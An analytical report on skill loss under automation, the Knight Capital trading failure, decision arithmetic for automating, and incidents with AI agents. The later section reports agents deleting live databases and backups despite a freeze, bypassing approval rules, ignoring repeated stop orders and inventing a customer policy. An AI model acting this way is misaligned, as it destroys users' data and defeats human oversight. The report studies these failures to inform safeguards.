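| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
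| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven programmers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI and were no slower. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work. Those who ask questions may be the ones who want to learn, so requiring everyone to ask questions might help much less.

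Newer trials mostly agree. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with AI and 26 without. On one task, the AI users took 5.9 minutes on average and the others took 11.4. Immediately after the session, 48 percent of the AI users and 85 percent of the others could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in. Two days later, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. People can forget the wording of a line and still be able to repair the program, but the students without AI also did better on the quiz as a whole. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), coding agents improved students' productivity on a small game but harmed their understanding.

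Some forms of AI help have had better results. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, and those who got no help improved by 1.85 percent. The control group had less help than the one in the Turkish school, where students without AI still had their notes and textbook. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors in Poland. Those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it.

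### Losing a skill and never learning it

The experienced Polish doctors had a skill that could fade. The students and the Trio programmers were learning something new, and AI kept some of them from acquiring it. The evidence for harm to learning is stronger because it comes from randomized trials, although these lasted hours rather than years.

A firm should also worry more about workers who never learned a job than about those who have fallen out of practice. People who once knew a job well can draw on what they learned. The Boeing 747 pilots whose hand flying held up had learned it thoroughly first. Someone who has only ever approved the software's proposals has to be taught the job from the beginning.

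A firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice for years that it is losing the people who can do the work by hand. Suppose an invoice office has six clerks who learned the work that way, and one leaves every two years. The software handles the extra work, so the firm replaces none of them. After eight years it has saved money every year and still has two people who could run the office without the software. After twelve years it has nobody who could do that or train a successor. It could try to hire experienced clerks, but if its competitors also stopped hiring juniors, there will be few to hire.

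Continuing to hire juniors is not enough if they do all their work with AI from the first day. The problem also affects experienced staff, who become learners again whenever the work changes, for example when a new tax rule comes in. In the Trio experiment, AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience, including among people who had programmed for seven years or more.

### How far the older research applies

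Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes with generative AI. Earlier experiments studied trained operators doing bounded tasks, such as monitoring a process or keeping aircraft separated. Generative AI covers all four stages of automation at once, and nearly a billion people use it for almost anything, mostly without training.

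Nobody has properly tested how people cope when an AI tool they depend on fails in the middle of a job. The trials with students and programmers come close, but they measure what people learned. Most participants in the older automation experiments were also students, with only a few hours of training, so "trained operators" overstates their experience. It is most doubtful that those experiments apply to a member of the public who asks a chatbot about law one day and medicine the next. An accounts department has trained staff and a bounded task, so it is much closer to the conditions of the older research, even if the software is new.

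Mitchell and colleagues are more confident that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them, much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. They add that some users may never develop those skills. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan that is already running.

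This argument is plausible, but their position paper reports no new experiment on overseers. The trials above mostly used chat assistants, which leave users more to do than agents do. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents because users no longer have to work out what to ask. If they are right, the GPT-4o results understate the problem for firms that use agents today.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that firms have people practise regularly without AI, and plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. A firm could learn more by borrowing the test in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026). Novice programmers built a course enrolment system, some of them with AI, and one group could add AI-written code only after explaining it. The experimenters then switched off the AI,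 planted a fault in code the participants had already got working, and gave them 30 minutes to find and repair it by hand. A firm can run the same test on a copy of its own system, with the staff who would have to repair the real one.

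## Knight Capital, and whether accepting rare severe failures is rational

The novice programmers in that test had 30 minutes to find a fault that did no damage while they looked. On 1 August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, spent about 45 minutes looking for a fault in a live trading system, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, investigated and published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

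### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written new router code so that its customers could take part.

The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, to switch on the new function. This was safe only if Knight deleted Power Peg from every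 server.

Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

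After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were full. The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

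Senior staff saw the positions building up in an internal account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring program showed positions but not their limits, gave no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these positions came from.

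Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### What made the loss so large

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Speed explains much of this, since its system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. A human trader who misread 212 orders could have made 212 bad trades, and colleagues might have caught the mistake after the first few. The SEC likewise warned that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

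The router also repeated the same mistake in the same stocks at the same time. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and prices moved by more than 10 percent. Knight's own trades were probably moving prices against it.

Lost skill seems to have mattered less. The SEC did not report that Knight's staff were worse at their jobs than before the router existed. They were slow to connect the trades with Power Peg, a function the firm had not used for nine years, much like the Finnish accountants who did not know that their old software had recorded a yearly gap. But nobody, however well trained, could have kept up with the router by hand. The staff needed to know when to disconnect it, and the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50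 million.

Bainbridge had recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Knight already had automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm, given how much the system does without a person. It argues that existing risk frameworks concentrate on the first and largely neglect the second. The distinction is useful for understanding Knight, where the initial failure was an ordinary slip, a single missed copy, but there was almost nothing between the router and the exchanges to prevent harm.

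Severe failures can therefore follow deep automation even where people recover as well as they did before. Training staff to work by hand can help with slow recovery, but it doesn't stop a system from making 1,500 bad trades a second.

### The expected-value rule

Knight's missing safeguards were cheap, so the risk it took was hardly sensible. But even a firm with good safeguards will have failures, and it has to decide how much automation is worth that risk. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a rule for part of this decision, which is whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

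The rule requires an estimate of how often each of them misses a real failure and how often each raises a false alarm. It also requires how often failures occur, and what right and wrong decisions cost or bring in, which do not depend on who decides. The better choice is the one with the higher expected value, meaning the average result over many cases. If one counts only the cost of mistakes, the expected cost per case is

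p × (chance of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (chance of a false alarm) × (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of cases in which there is something to detect.

Suppose 1 in 100 invoices is fraudulent. A clerk misses 20 percent of the frauds and wrongly holds up 2 percent of the good invoices. Software misses 30 percent of the frauds but holds up only 0.5 percent of the good invoices. A false alarm costs $50 and a missed fraud $5,000. The clerk's mistakes then cost an average of $10.99 per invoice and the software's $15.25, so the clerk is the better choice, ignoring wages. If a missed fraud costs only $500, the clerk's mistakes average $1.99 and the software's $1.75, so the software is better. At these error rates, the two are equal when a missed fraud costs about $740, and the clerk is better above that amount.

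Knight's staff could have used the same arithmetic to decide when to disconnect the router. Suppose a needless ten-minute stop would have cost the firm $1 million in lost business (an invented figure). Ten minutes of the real malfunction cost about $100 million, so disconnecting is the better bet once the chance of a malfunction is above 1 percent. Hardly anyone can work this out while the positions are growing, which is a good reason to set the threshold in advance.

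### Three ways to run one function

A firm can compare degrees of automation in much the same way, by adding the running cost of each to its expected loss from failures. The invented figures below are for one business function, in millions of dollars a year.

| Arrangement | Running cost | Chance of a severe failure in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
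| People only | 10 | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| AI advises, people decide | 6 | 3% | 10 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| AI decides | 3 | 1% | 200 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Letting the AI decide is the cheapest arrangement, even though each of its failures costs 50 times as much as a failure of people working alone. On these numbers, it is rational for a firm to accept rare, severe breakdowns in exchange for everyday efficiency.

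The result depends on the assumed cost and chance of a failure, though. Before counting its own failures, the AI that decides costs 3.3 million a year less than the total cost of the AI that advises. That advantage disappears if a failure costs more than 330 million instead of 200 million, or if the yearly chance of one is above 1.65 percent instead of 1 percent.

The loss may also grow after the firm has made its choice, because failures take longer to repair as people who know the work leave. If this adds 8 percent a year to the loss, it passes 330 million after seven years, which is how long the Finnish accountants used their software before losing it. By then the firm can't easily go back to the advisory arrangement, which needs people who can make the decisions. An automatic stop that cut the loss from 200 million to 50 million would lower the expected loss from 2.0 million to 0.5 million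 a year, so it would be worth paying up to 1.5 million a year for one.

In expected value terms, one loss of 200 million is equal to a hundred losses of 2 million. Expected value is a reasonable guide for a firm that will survive the large loss and can average it over many years or functions, but a poor one for a firm that the loss would bankrupt. Knight had serious capital problems after August 2012, and eleven months later its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

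Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. A well-known one in decision theory is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst year costs 14 million with people only, 16 million when the AI advises and 203 million when the AI decides. Minimax selects people only, which costs an average of 3.9 million more per year than having the AI advise but makes the worst year only 2 million better. Few firms would accept that. It seems more sensible to rule out any arrangement whose worst year the firm could not survive, then choose the one with the lowest average cost from the rest. A firm that could survive a loss of up to 100 million would have the AI advise.

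### How little a clean record proves

All of this assumes that the firm knows the 1 percent figure. Suppose its only evidence is that the AI has run for some years without a severe failure. If the true chance were 1.65 percent a year, the probability of no severe failure in n years would be 0.9835 to the power n, which falls to 5 percent at about n = 180. The firm would therefore need about 180 function-years (one function running for one year) without a severe failure to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 1.65 percent a year. If one severe failure occurred, it would need about 286.

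Even if the true chance of a severe failure is 1 percent a year, the firm has only a 16 percent chance of going 180 years without one.

However, a firm does not need 95 percent confidence to make a reasonable bet, because the expected-value rule uses the best estimate. Suppose managers initially think the annual chance of a severe failure is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, which averages 3 percent. Ten years without one lower the average only to 2.6 percent, and it takes about 40 to bring it below 1.65 percent. That is far less than the 180 years needed for 95 percent confidence, but longer than any firm has used its present AI.

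If 180 similar firms pooled their experience, they would collect 180 function-years in one year. But if they all use the same supplier's model, one bad update can hit all of them on the same day, so their combined records provide little more evidence than one firm's. Past records are also a guide to future failures only if the system stays the same. Power Peg sat on Knight's servers for seven years after the firm unknowingly disabled its counter. It did no harm in that time because nothing switched it on until Knight reused the flag, so those seven years provided no information about what would happen on 1 August.

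Past losses can mislead in the same way. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster recovery exercise when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A worst-case estimate based on that loss would have been too low by a factor of 60.

Failures may also come in clusters, in which case a yearly chance is the wrong way to describe them. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) used records of coding sessions to compare two models that predict when an AI agent will make an error. The first used only the context, such as the code project and how long the session had lasted. The second also let each past error raise the expected rate of further ones, with an effect that fades over time. The second model predicted new sessions better, and a similar comparison on 950 runs of other multi-step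 tasks gave the same result. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. In the coding data, the test sessions contained only 52 errors, and the error labels are provisional.

If errors do cluster, a firm could also let the AI decide in quiet periods and take back control after an error. Yan and colleagues simulated this. In their model, work led by people was the most expensive and gave the steadiest and best results, while work by the AI alone was the cheapest and most volatile. Switching between them did better overall than either. However, the model assumes that the human controller is reliable and sees incidents in time, and both assumptions are doubtful after a long period of deep automation. The researchers acknowledge that late detection would let incidents pile up before anyone takes over, and that this may make constant supervision more valuable.

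High-stakes organizations often respond to such uncertainty cautiously. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who decides task by task whether to delegate to an AI. The net benefit of delegating is 1 − V/q, where V is the AI's error on that task and q is the most error the user can accept. A user who knows V delegates whenever V is no greater than q. An organization that doesn't know V and can't tolerate a mistake uses a high estimate that is very probably above the true value, so it delegates less than would be ideal. It also learns less, because it collects experience only on the tasks it has delegated.

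The invented firm would have to wait for 180 function-years without a severe failure, and these can't accumulate while people still make the decisions. It could instead have the AI record its own decisions alongside people's for a few years, without acting on them, and count the ones that would have done serious damage. This would reveal bad judgments but not a failure like Knight's, which came from the way the firm installed the software.

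### Losses that fall on somebody else

In the example so far, the firm pays for its own failures. Suppose now that a failure of the AI that decides would cost 400 million, but the firm can lose only 100 million before going bankrupt. Customers, suppliers and others would bear the remaining 300 million.

| Arrangement | Yearly total the firm counts | Yearly total for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, people decide | 6.3 | 6.3 |
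| AI decides | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The firm lets the AI decide because this saves it 2.3 million a year, although it leaves the firm and everyone else, taken together, 0.7 million worse off. This can happen even if no manager misjudges anything. On these figures, a firm would choose the advisory arrangement only if it had more than 330 million to lose.

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, points out that insolvency also limits the liability of large firms, but only in large catastrophes. Insurance can correct the firm's choice. If the firm had to insure the full loss at a fair price, the AI that decides would cost 3 million to run and 4 million to insure, making the advisory arrangement cheaper again. But the firm has no reason to buy such cover voluntarily, since it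 would be paying to protect other people, so the paper concludes that the law must require it.

The same paper mentions an objection by the economist Randolph Beard, who showed in 1990 that limited assets can also encourage care. If a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors can't take the money it has already spent on precautions, so precautions are in effect cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt. This effect is small when failures are rare. With a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy, precautions are only about 1 percent cheaper, while in the example above the firm escapes three quarters of the loss.

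Compulsory insurance has a different weakness because the insurer also has to estimate the 1 percent. The insurer has an advantage over a single firm, because it sees the failures of all its clients and can ask for safeguards, such as an automatic stop, before it offers cover. But if the clients use the same AI, the insurer may have to pay all of them at once.

Knight bore most of the loss itself, so limited liability does not explain what happened. Its orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under its rule on controlling the risks of market access, according to an SEC press release (2013). The fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. The firm had a strong financial reason to have a second technician check the servers but did not do so.

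### Competition, short tenure and disaster myopia

A careful firm may also have to compete with one that lets the AI decide. The rival spends 3 million a year on the function while the careful firm spends 6 million, and the rival has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a severe failure. It can undercut the careful firm for all of that time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this as a market failure, in which competing firms do not bear the full social cost of unchecked AI work. In the model, the outcome depends heavily on how much unchecked risk costs the firm itself, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, disclosure rules or damage to its reputation. As that cost approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level, and others bear the risk of catastrophe.

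Competition does not cause this harm where firms pay for their own failures. In the original example, letting the AI decide really is the cheapest arrangement, so competition would spread it for good reason. Customers can also punish a failure by leaving, as the Finnish firm risked when a client asked how it could trust the figures, but only if they can see what went wrong and have somewhere else to go. The same model implies that a liable firm has more reason to check its AI agents when it has more of them, because more of its money is at risk.

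Short tenures also make managers less cautious. If a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a manager who stays four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before it happens. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that investors and competitors reward near-term gains more reliably than spending on apprenticeships or spare staff. He cites older research that links pressure for quick results to underinvestment in training. Neither his paper nor the arithmetic above measures how often managers automate too deeply for this reason.

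Managers can be made personally responsible by having part of their bonus paid years later or by having to sign for the firm's controls, but signatures are of little use when the people who sign have not asked what could go wrong. The market access rule required such a signature, and Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the error and believed that the firm was in compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him.

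Disaster myopia is the tendency to assume that a disaster will not happen because it has not happened lately. Knight's reviewers showed this tendency. The compliance department and the technical staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After the $7.5 million loss in October 2011, Knight restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had designed its responses to prevent the exact same problem from recurring.

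It is hard to tell from outside whether a manager is myopic or has a reasonable estimate and has been lucky. A severe failure with a 1 percent yearly chance has an 82 percent chance of not occurring in 20 years, so a careful manager should also expect a long quiet period. A myopic manager infers far too much from that period, for example by starting out unsure whether the yearly chance is 1 or 5 percent and becoming certain after ten years without a failure that it is 1 percent. Rules can help, and financial regulators in some countries now require firms to plan for a failure whether or not they think it likely.

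### Proposals to limit substitution

Several papers from 2026 argue that firms should restrict how far AI replaces people. Rohde describes how firms come to replace too many. AI produces plausible work, so managers infer that the firm no longer needs the underlying ability and hire fewer people. The harm builds up slowly as staff spend time on checking, knowledge leaves the firm and nobody trains successors. He calls the early misjudgment "masking" and the later loss "erosion", and compares both to debt. His paper synthesizes other people's research and has no data of its own.

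He argues partly that AI's work is still not good enough. He cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools on their own large projects but believed they had been faster. The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, but its figure applies to the tools of that time. This part of his argument weakens as AI improves, but the part about lost ability does not, because people practice less as the AI becomes more reliable.

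*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* argues for keeping human expertise on grounds that a profit-seeking firm might accept. It treats expertise as a way to control risk and protect revenue, since a function that depends entirely on one automated process has a single point of failure. It also rejects the idea that a firm can let its skills go because better AI will arrive in time. Applied to the example, its argument is that the loss of 200 million is an underestimate and that keeping skilled people reduces it. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that the reduction is worth the salaries. In Gan and Gan's model, even an organization that bears all the harm lets much of its skill lapse.

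*When Not to Automate*, from a research group at the bank Santander, turns the idea into a procedure for deciding whether to automate each role. The role must pass five gates in order.

| Gate | Condition for passing | What happens if the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | At least 15% | People keep the role |
| Loss of expert knowledge | Score below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| Loss of resilience | Score below 0.70 | People keep the role |
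| Exposure to regulation | Score below 0.70 | AI does the work under human supervision |
| Loss of public trust | Score below 0.70 | AI assists and people decide |

A role that passes all five gates can still get human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. Because savings count only at the first gate, large savings cannot offset a serious risk, as they could in an expected-value calculation.

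The weights and thresholds come from a consensus among the bank's researchers, who applied the procedure to stylized versions of a few roles. The resilience gate seems lenient. In one example, a loan-approval role passes with a score of about 0.61 despite having no manual fallback, little ability to detect new threats and three other systems that depend on it. The scores also include no estimate of how often the AI will fail severely or how much such a failure would cost, so a potential loss of 200 million could get the same score as one of 400 million.

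The procedure also has a warning about the process as a whole, meant for cases where each step looks safe to automate but little human work remains. It appears when automated steps make up at least 80 percent of the working time and no regulation requires a person at any step. A single legally required human step therefore prevents the warning, whether the person is a skilled underwriter or someone who approves hundreds of cases a day without reading them.

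Its most useful feature is that it projects the scores up to five years ahead. The score for lost knowledge rises by 0.03 a year, because people forget how to do the work the AI does for them. A senior role in one of the examples passes today at 0.56 but would fail in the fifth year at 0.71. A role like this gets approval on the condition that the firm reviews it again in the fifth year, but by then the firm may have already lost much of the human knowledge it would be deciding whether to keep.

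The risk score for resilience, by contrast, is projected to fall by 0.02 a year, on the assumption that AI becomes more reliable. Fewer failures are a gain, but the score is also supposed to cover whether people can still do the work by hand, an ability the Finnish accountants lost while their software ran without trouble. A firm that uses the procedure could replace the assumed rate with its own by timing once a year how long its staff take to run the function without the AI.

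## AI agents with authority over company systems, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the invented firm in the last example, real firms that give AI agents access to their systems know much more about the savings than about the failures. Researchers have measured how much agents add to everyday output, mostly in software development, but the public record of failures consists of accounts of individual incidents.

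### More code, and fewer people reading it

Software work is easy to measure because every change is recorded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

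The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because that increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. This may be high for a typical firm, because the company was unusually keen on AI. In its older code, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

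Output rose without a visible increase in the rate of mistakes. Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up about the same share of all pull requests as before, so routine performance improved on the usual measures.

Meanwhile, the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

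Thinner review makes the flat revert rate weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The thinner review looks more like overload than complacency, since pull requests written with AI were about as likely to get a human reviewer as others by the same author in the same month. Whatever the cause, fewer people at the company have read the code they would have to repair.

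A second dataset, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 percent of those without traces of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. But weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a small number of very productive contributors may account for it.

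Writing more code also does not lead to a proportional increase in software delivered. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted every kind of AI coding tool, up to agents that work unattended, saved 180 percent more code changes but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

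Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. If they are right, a firm can get the rest of the gain only by speeding up those steps or removing people from them. The company that He and colleagues studied began to remove people from review by approving some pull requests automatically. But people also learn what a system does by reviewing changes to it, so review helps maintain their ability to recover from failures even though it limits everyday output.

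Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40 percent of respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said their firm was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller firms the figure stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, about the same as the year before. The scaling figures overstate how many firms have handed a whole function to agents, because a firm can scale agents within a function without handing it over.

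### Deleted databases and a disputed outage

Some agents with real authority over company systems have failed badly. (The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents is a different kind of case, because it happened in a test and not in a delegated business function.)

In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent from the software firm Replit that could change his company's live database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had ordered a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, but it ran destructive commands and deleted the database. He learned of this only afterward, from a message in which the agent admitted that it had acted without permission. The freeze was a written instruction, so the agent could still delete data.

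In 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS carried out a similar deletion in about nine seconds. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent erased the live database and every backup stored at the same level, using an access token, a kind of password for programs, that was issued for managing internet domains but also permitted deletions in the live system. As with Knight's router, even a skilled employee watching the screen would hardly have had time to react, and the firm had no safeguard to block the deletion.

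The third case is disputed. In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused it. Wang and colleagues repeat the press account as fact. In that account, an engineer assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the rule requiring two people to approve changes to a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's information came from four unnamed people, and Amazon never published its internal report.

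Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access rights. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

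Both versions say that somebody had access that was too broad, and they differ more about the blame than about the events. Amazon is right that one incident can't show that AI tools make more mistakes than people do. But its argument treats the access as the whole cause. An engineer with the same rights would still have had to decide to delete the environment, and might have asked a colleague first. The harm was small because customers can wait 13 hours to look at their spending. The same error would have done much more harm to a service that other companies run on, like the one hit by the AWS outage of October 2025.

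Agents that deal with customers or their data can fail without deleting anything. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, used an AI support agent that signed its replies "Sam". When customers asked about a login bug, the agent attributed it to a rule limiting each subscription to one device, but no such rule existed. Customers took the reply as an official statement and complained in public, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions, so they noticed the effects of the failure as it was harming them.

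At a financial services firm, someone got an AI agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The agent's job was reconciliation, checking that two sets of accounts agree. The export didn't require human approval, and the firm's system logged it only after the data had left.

For most of these cases, Wang and colleagues describe the damage in detail but not how long recovery took or whether staff could do the work by hand in the meantime. The two public repositories they used do not record whether people could undo the damage. This is the information a firm most needs to judge how well it could recover. The deletions also show the limits of practice. The Finnish accountants relearned their task from old client files that they could still open. If an agent erases the records and the backups, even staff who remember the work perfectly have nothing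 to work from, so a firm needs at least one copy that the agent cannot reach.

### How failures change when agents work alone

Wang and colleagues analyzed 695 incidents from those repositories, which collect press reports and other public accounts of harm from AI. They read the reports behind each incident and sorted the breakdowns into 12 types. Each incident could belong to more than one type. They also recorded how much autonomy the system had. In 453 incidents a person took part at every step, and in the other 242 the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or watched.

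All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. The table shows the four types that concern what happens after an error.

| What went wrong | A person took part at every step | The agent led the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 114 incidents. Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report with invented references. | 38 incidents. An agent from the app-building firm Lovable wrote a faulty login check, and more than 170 apps went live with it. |
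| Nobody had time to stop it | 6 incidents. An Apple news alert named a darts champion before the final. | 54 incidents. An agent erased the PocketOS database in nine seconds. |
| People tried to stop it and failed | 25 incidents. A companion chatbot kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. | 17 incidents. A telecoms firm's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it. |
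| Nobody could repair the damage | 22 incidents. Microsoft's Copilot repeated false claims about a journalist three days after their removal. | 20 incidents. A Google coding agent erased a whole section of a user's disk, bypassing the recycle bin. |

An agent's wrong action, unlike a wrong answer, takes effect before a person can ignore or correct it. People who regained control of an autonomous agent often had to do so from outside the conversation in which they were directing it. One of Meta's AI safety directors, for example, repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting messages from her inbox, but it continued. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, she had lost more than 200 emails.

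Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how a firm sets up an agent, not only on the underlying model. They warn against relying on approval steps. An agent may skip the step or act with the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. The step may be missing for the one action that matters, or people may approve without looking. Like Bainbridge, who recommended automatic shutdown, they want designers to build in limits beforehand. For instance, one user found that his agent had bought eggs. A designer can prevent this by giving an agent permission to report the price of eggs but not to buy them.

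The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive. Nobody ran the same model on the same task under different arrangements, which is the test Wang and colleagues propose. The autonomous incidents also come mostly from the later years of the 2016 to 2026 record, so the agents differ in capability as well as autonomy. Some of the contrast follows from the definitions. A person who takes part at every step usually has a chance to intervene, so most cases without such a chance would be expected to involve autonomous agents, as 54 of the 60 did. The 695 incidents also include companion chatbots, voice assistants and a fatal car crash, so many have little to do with business functions.

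### A map of imagined risks

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate failures that have not yet reached the news. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and had it write up to five things that could go wrong if agents took part in each task. The model produced 8,356 hypothetical scenarios and labeled each by severity and by whether the agent assisted or replaced a worker. La Malfa and colleagues state that the shares of scenarios with each label do not estimate how often the risks occur at work.

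In the largest category, with 30.6 percent of scenarios, agents act wrongly, for example by misreading data. In the second largest, with 21.3 percent, workers lose their skills or their ability to oversee the agent. In 97 percent of these, the agent only assists the worker. Scenarios in which agents replace workers more often describe financial losses and breakdowns in operations. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that keeping a person involved does not by itself ensure safety.

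The conclusion is reasonable, and the air traffic control study, in which volunteers stopped looking beyond the highlighted aircraft, supports it better than the scenarios do. But a firm that plans to replace its staff should not take reassurance from the 97 percent. A real firm loses its workers' skill when they leave, and the count hardly includes that loss because a scenario in which the agent does the whole job has no worker whose skill could fade.

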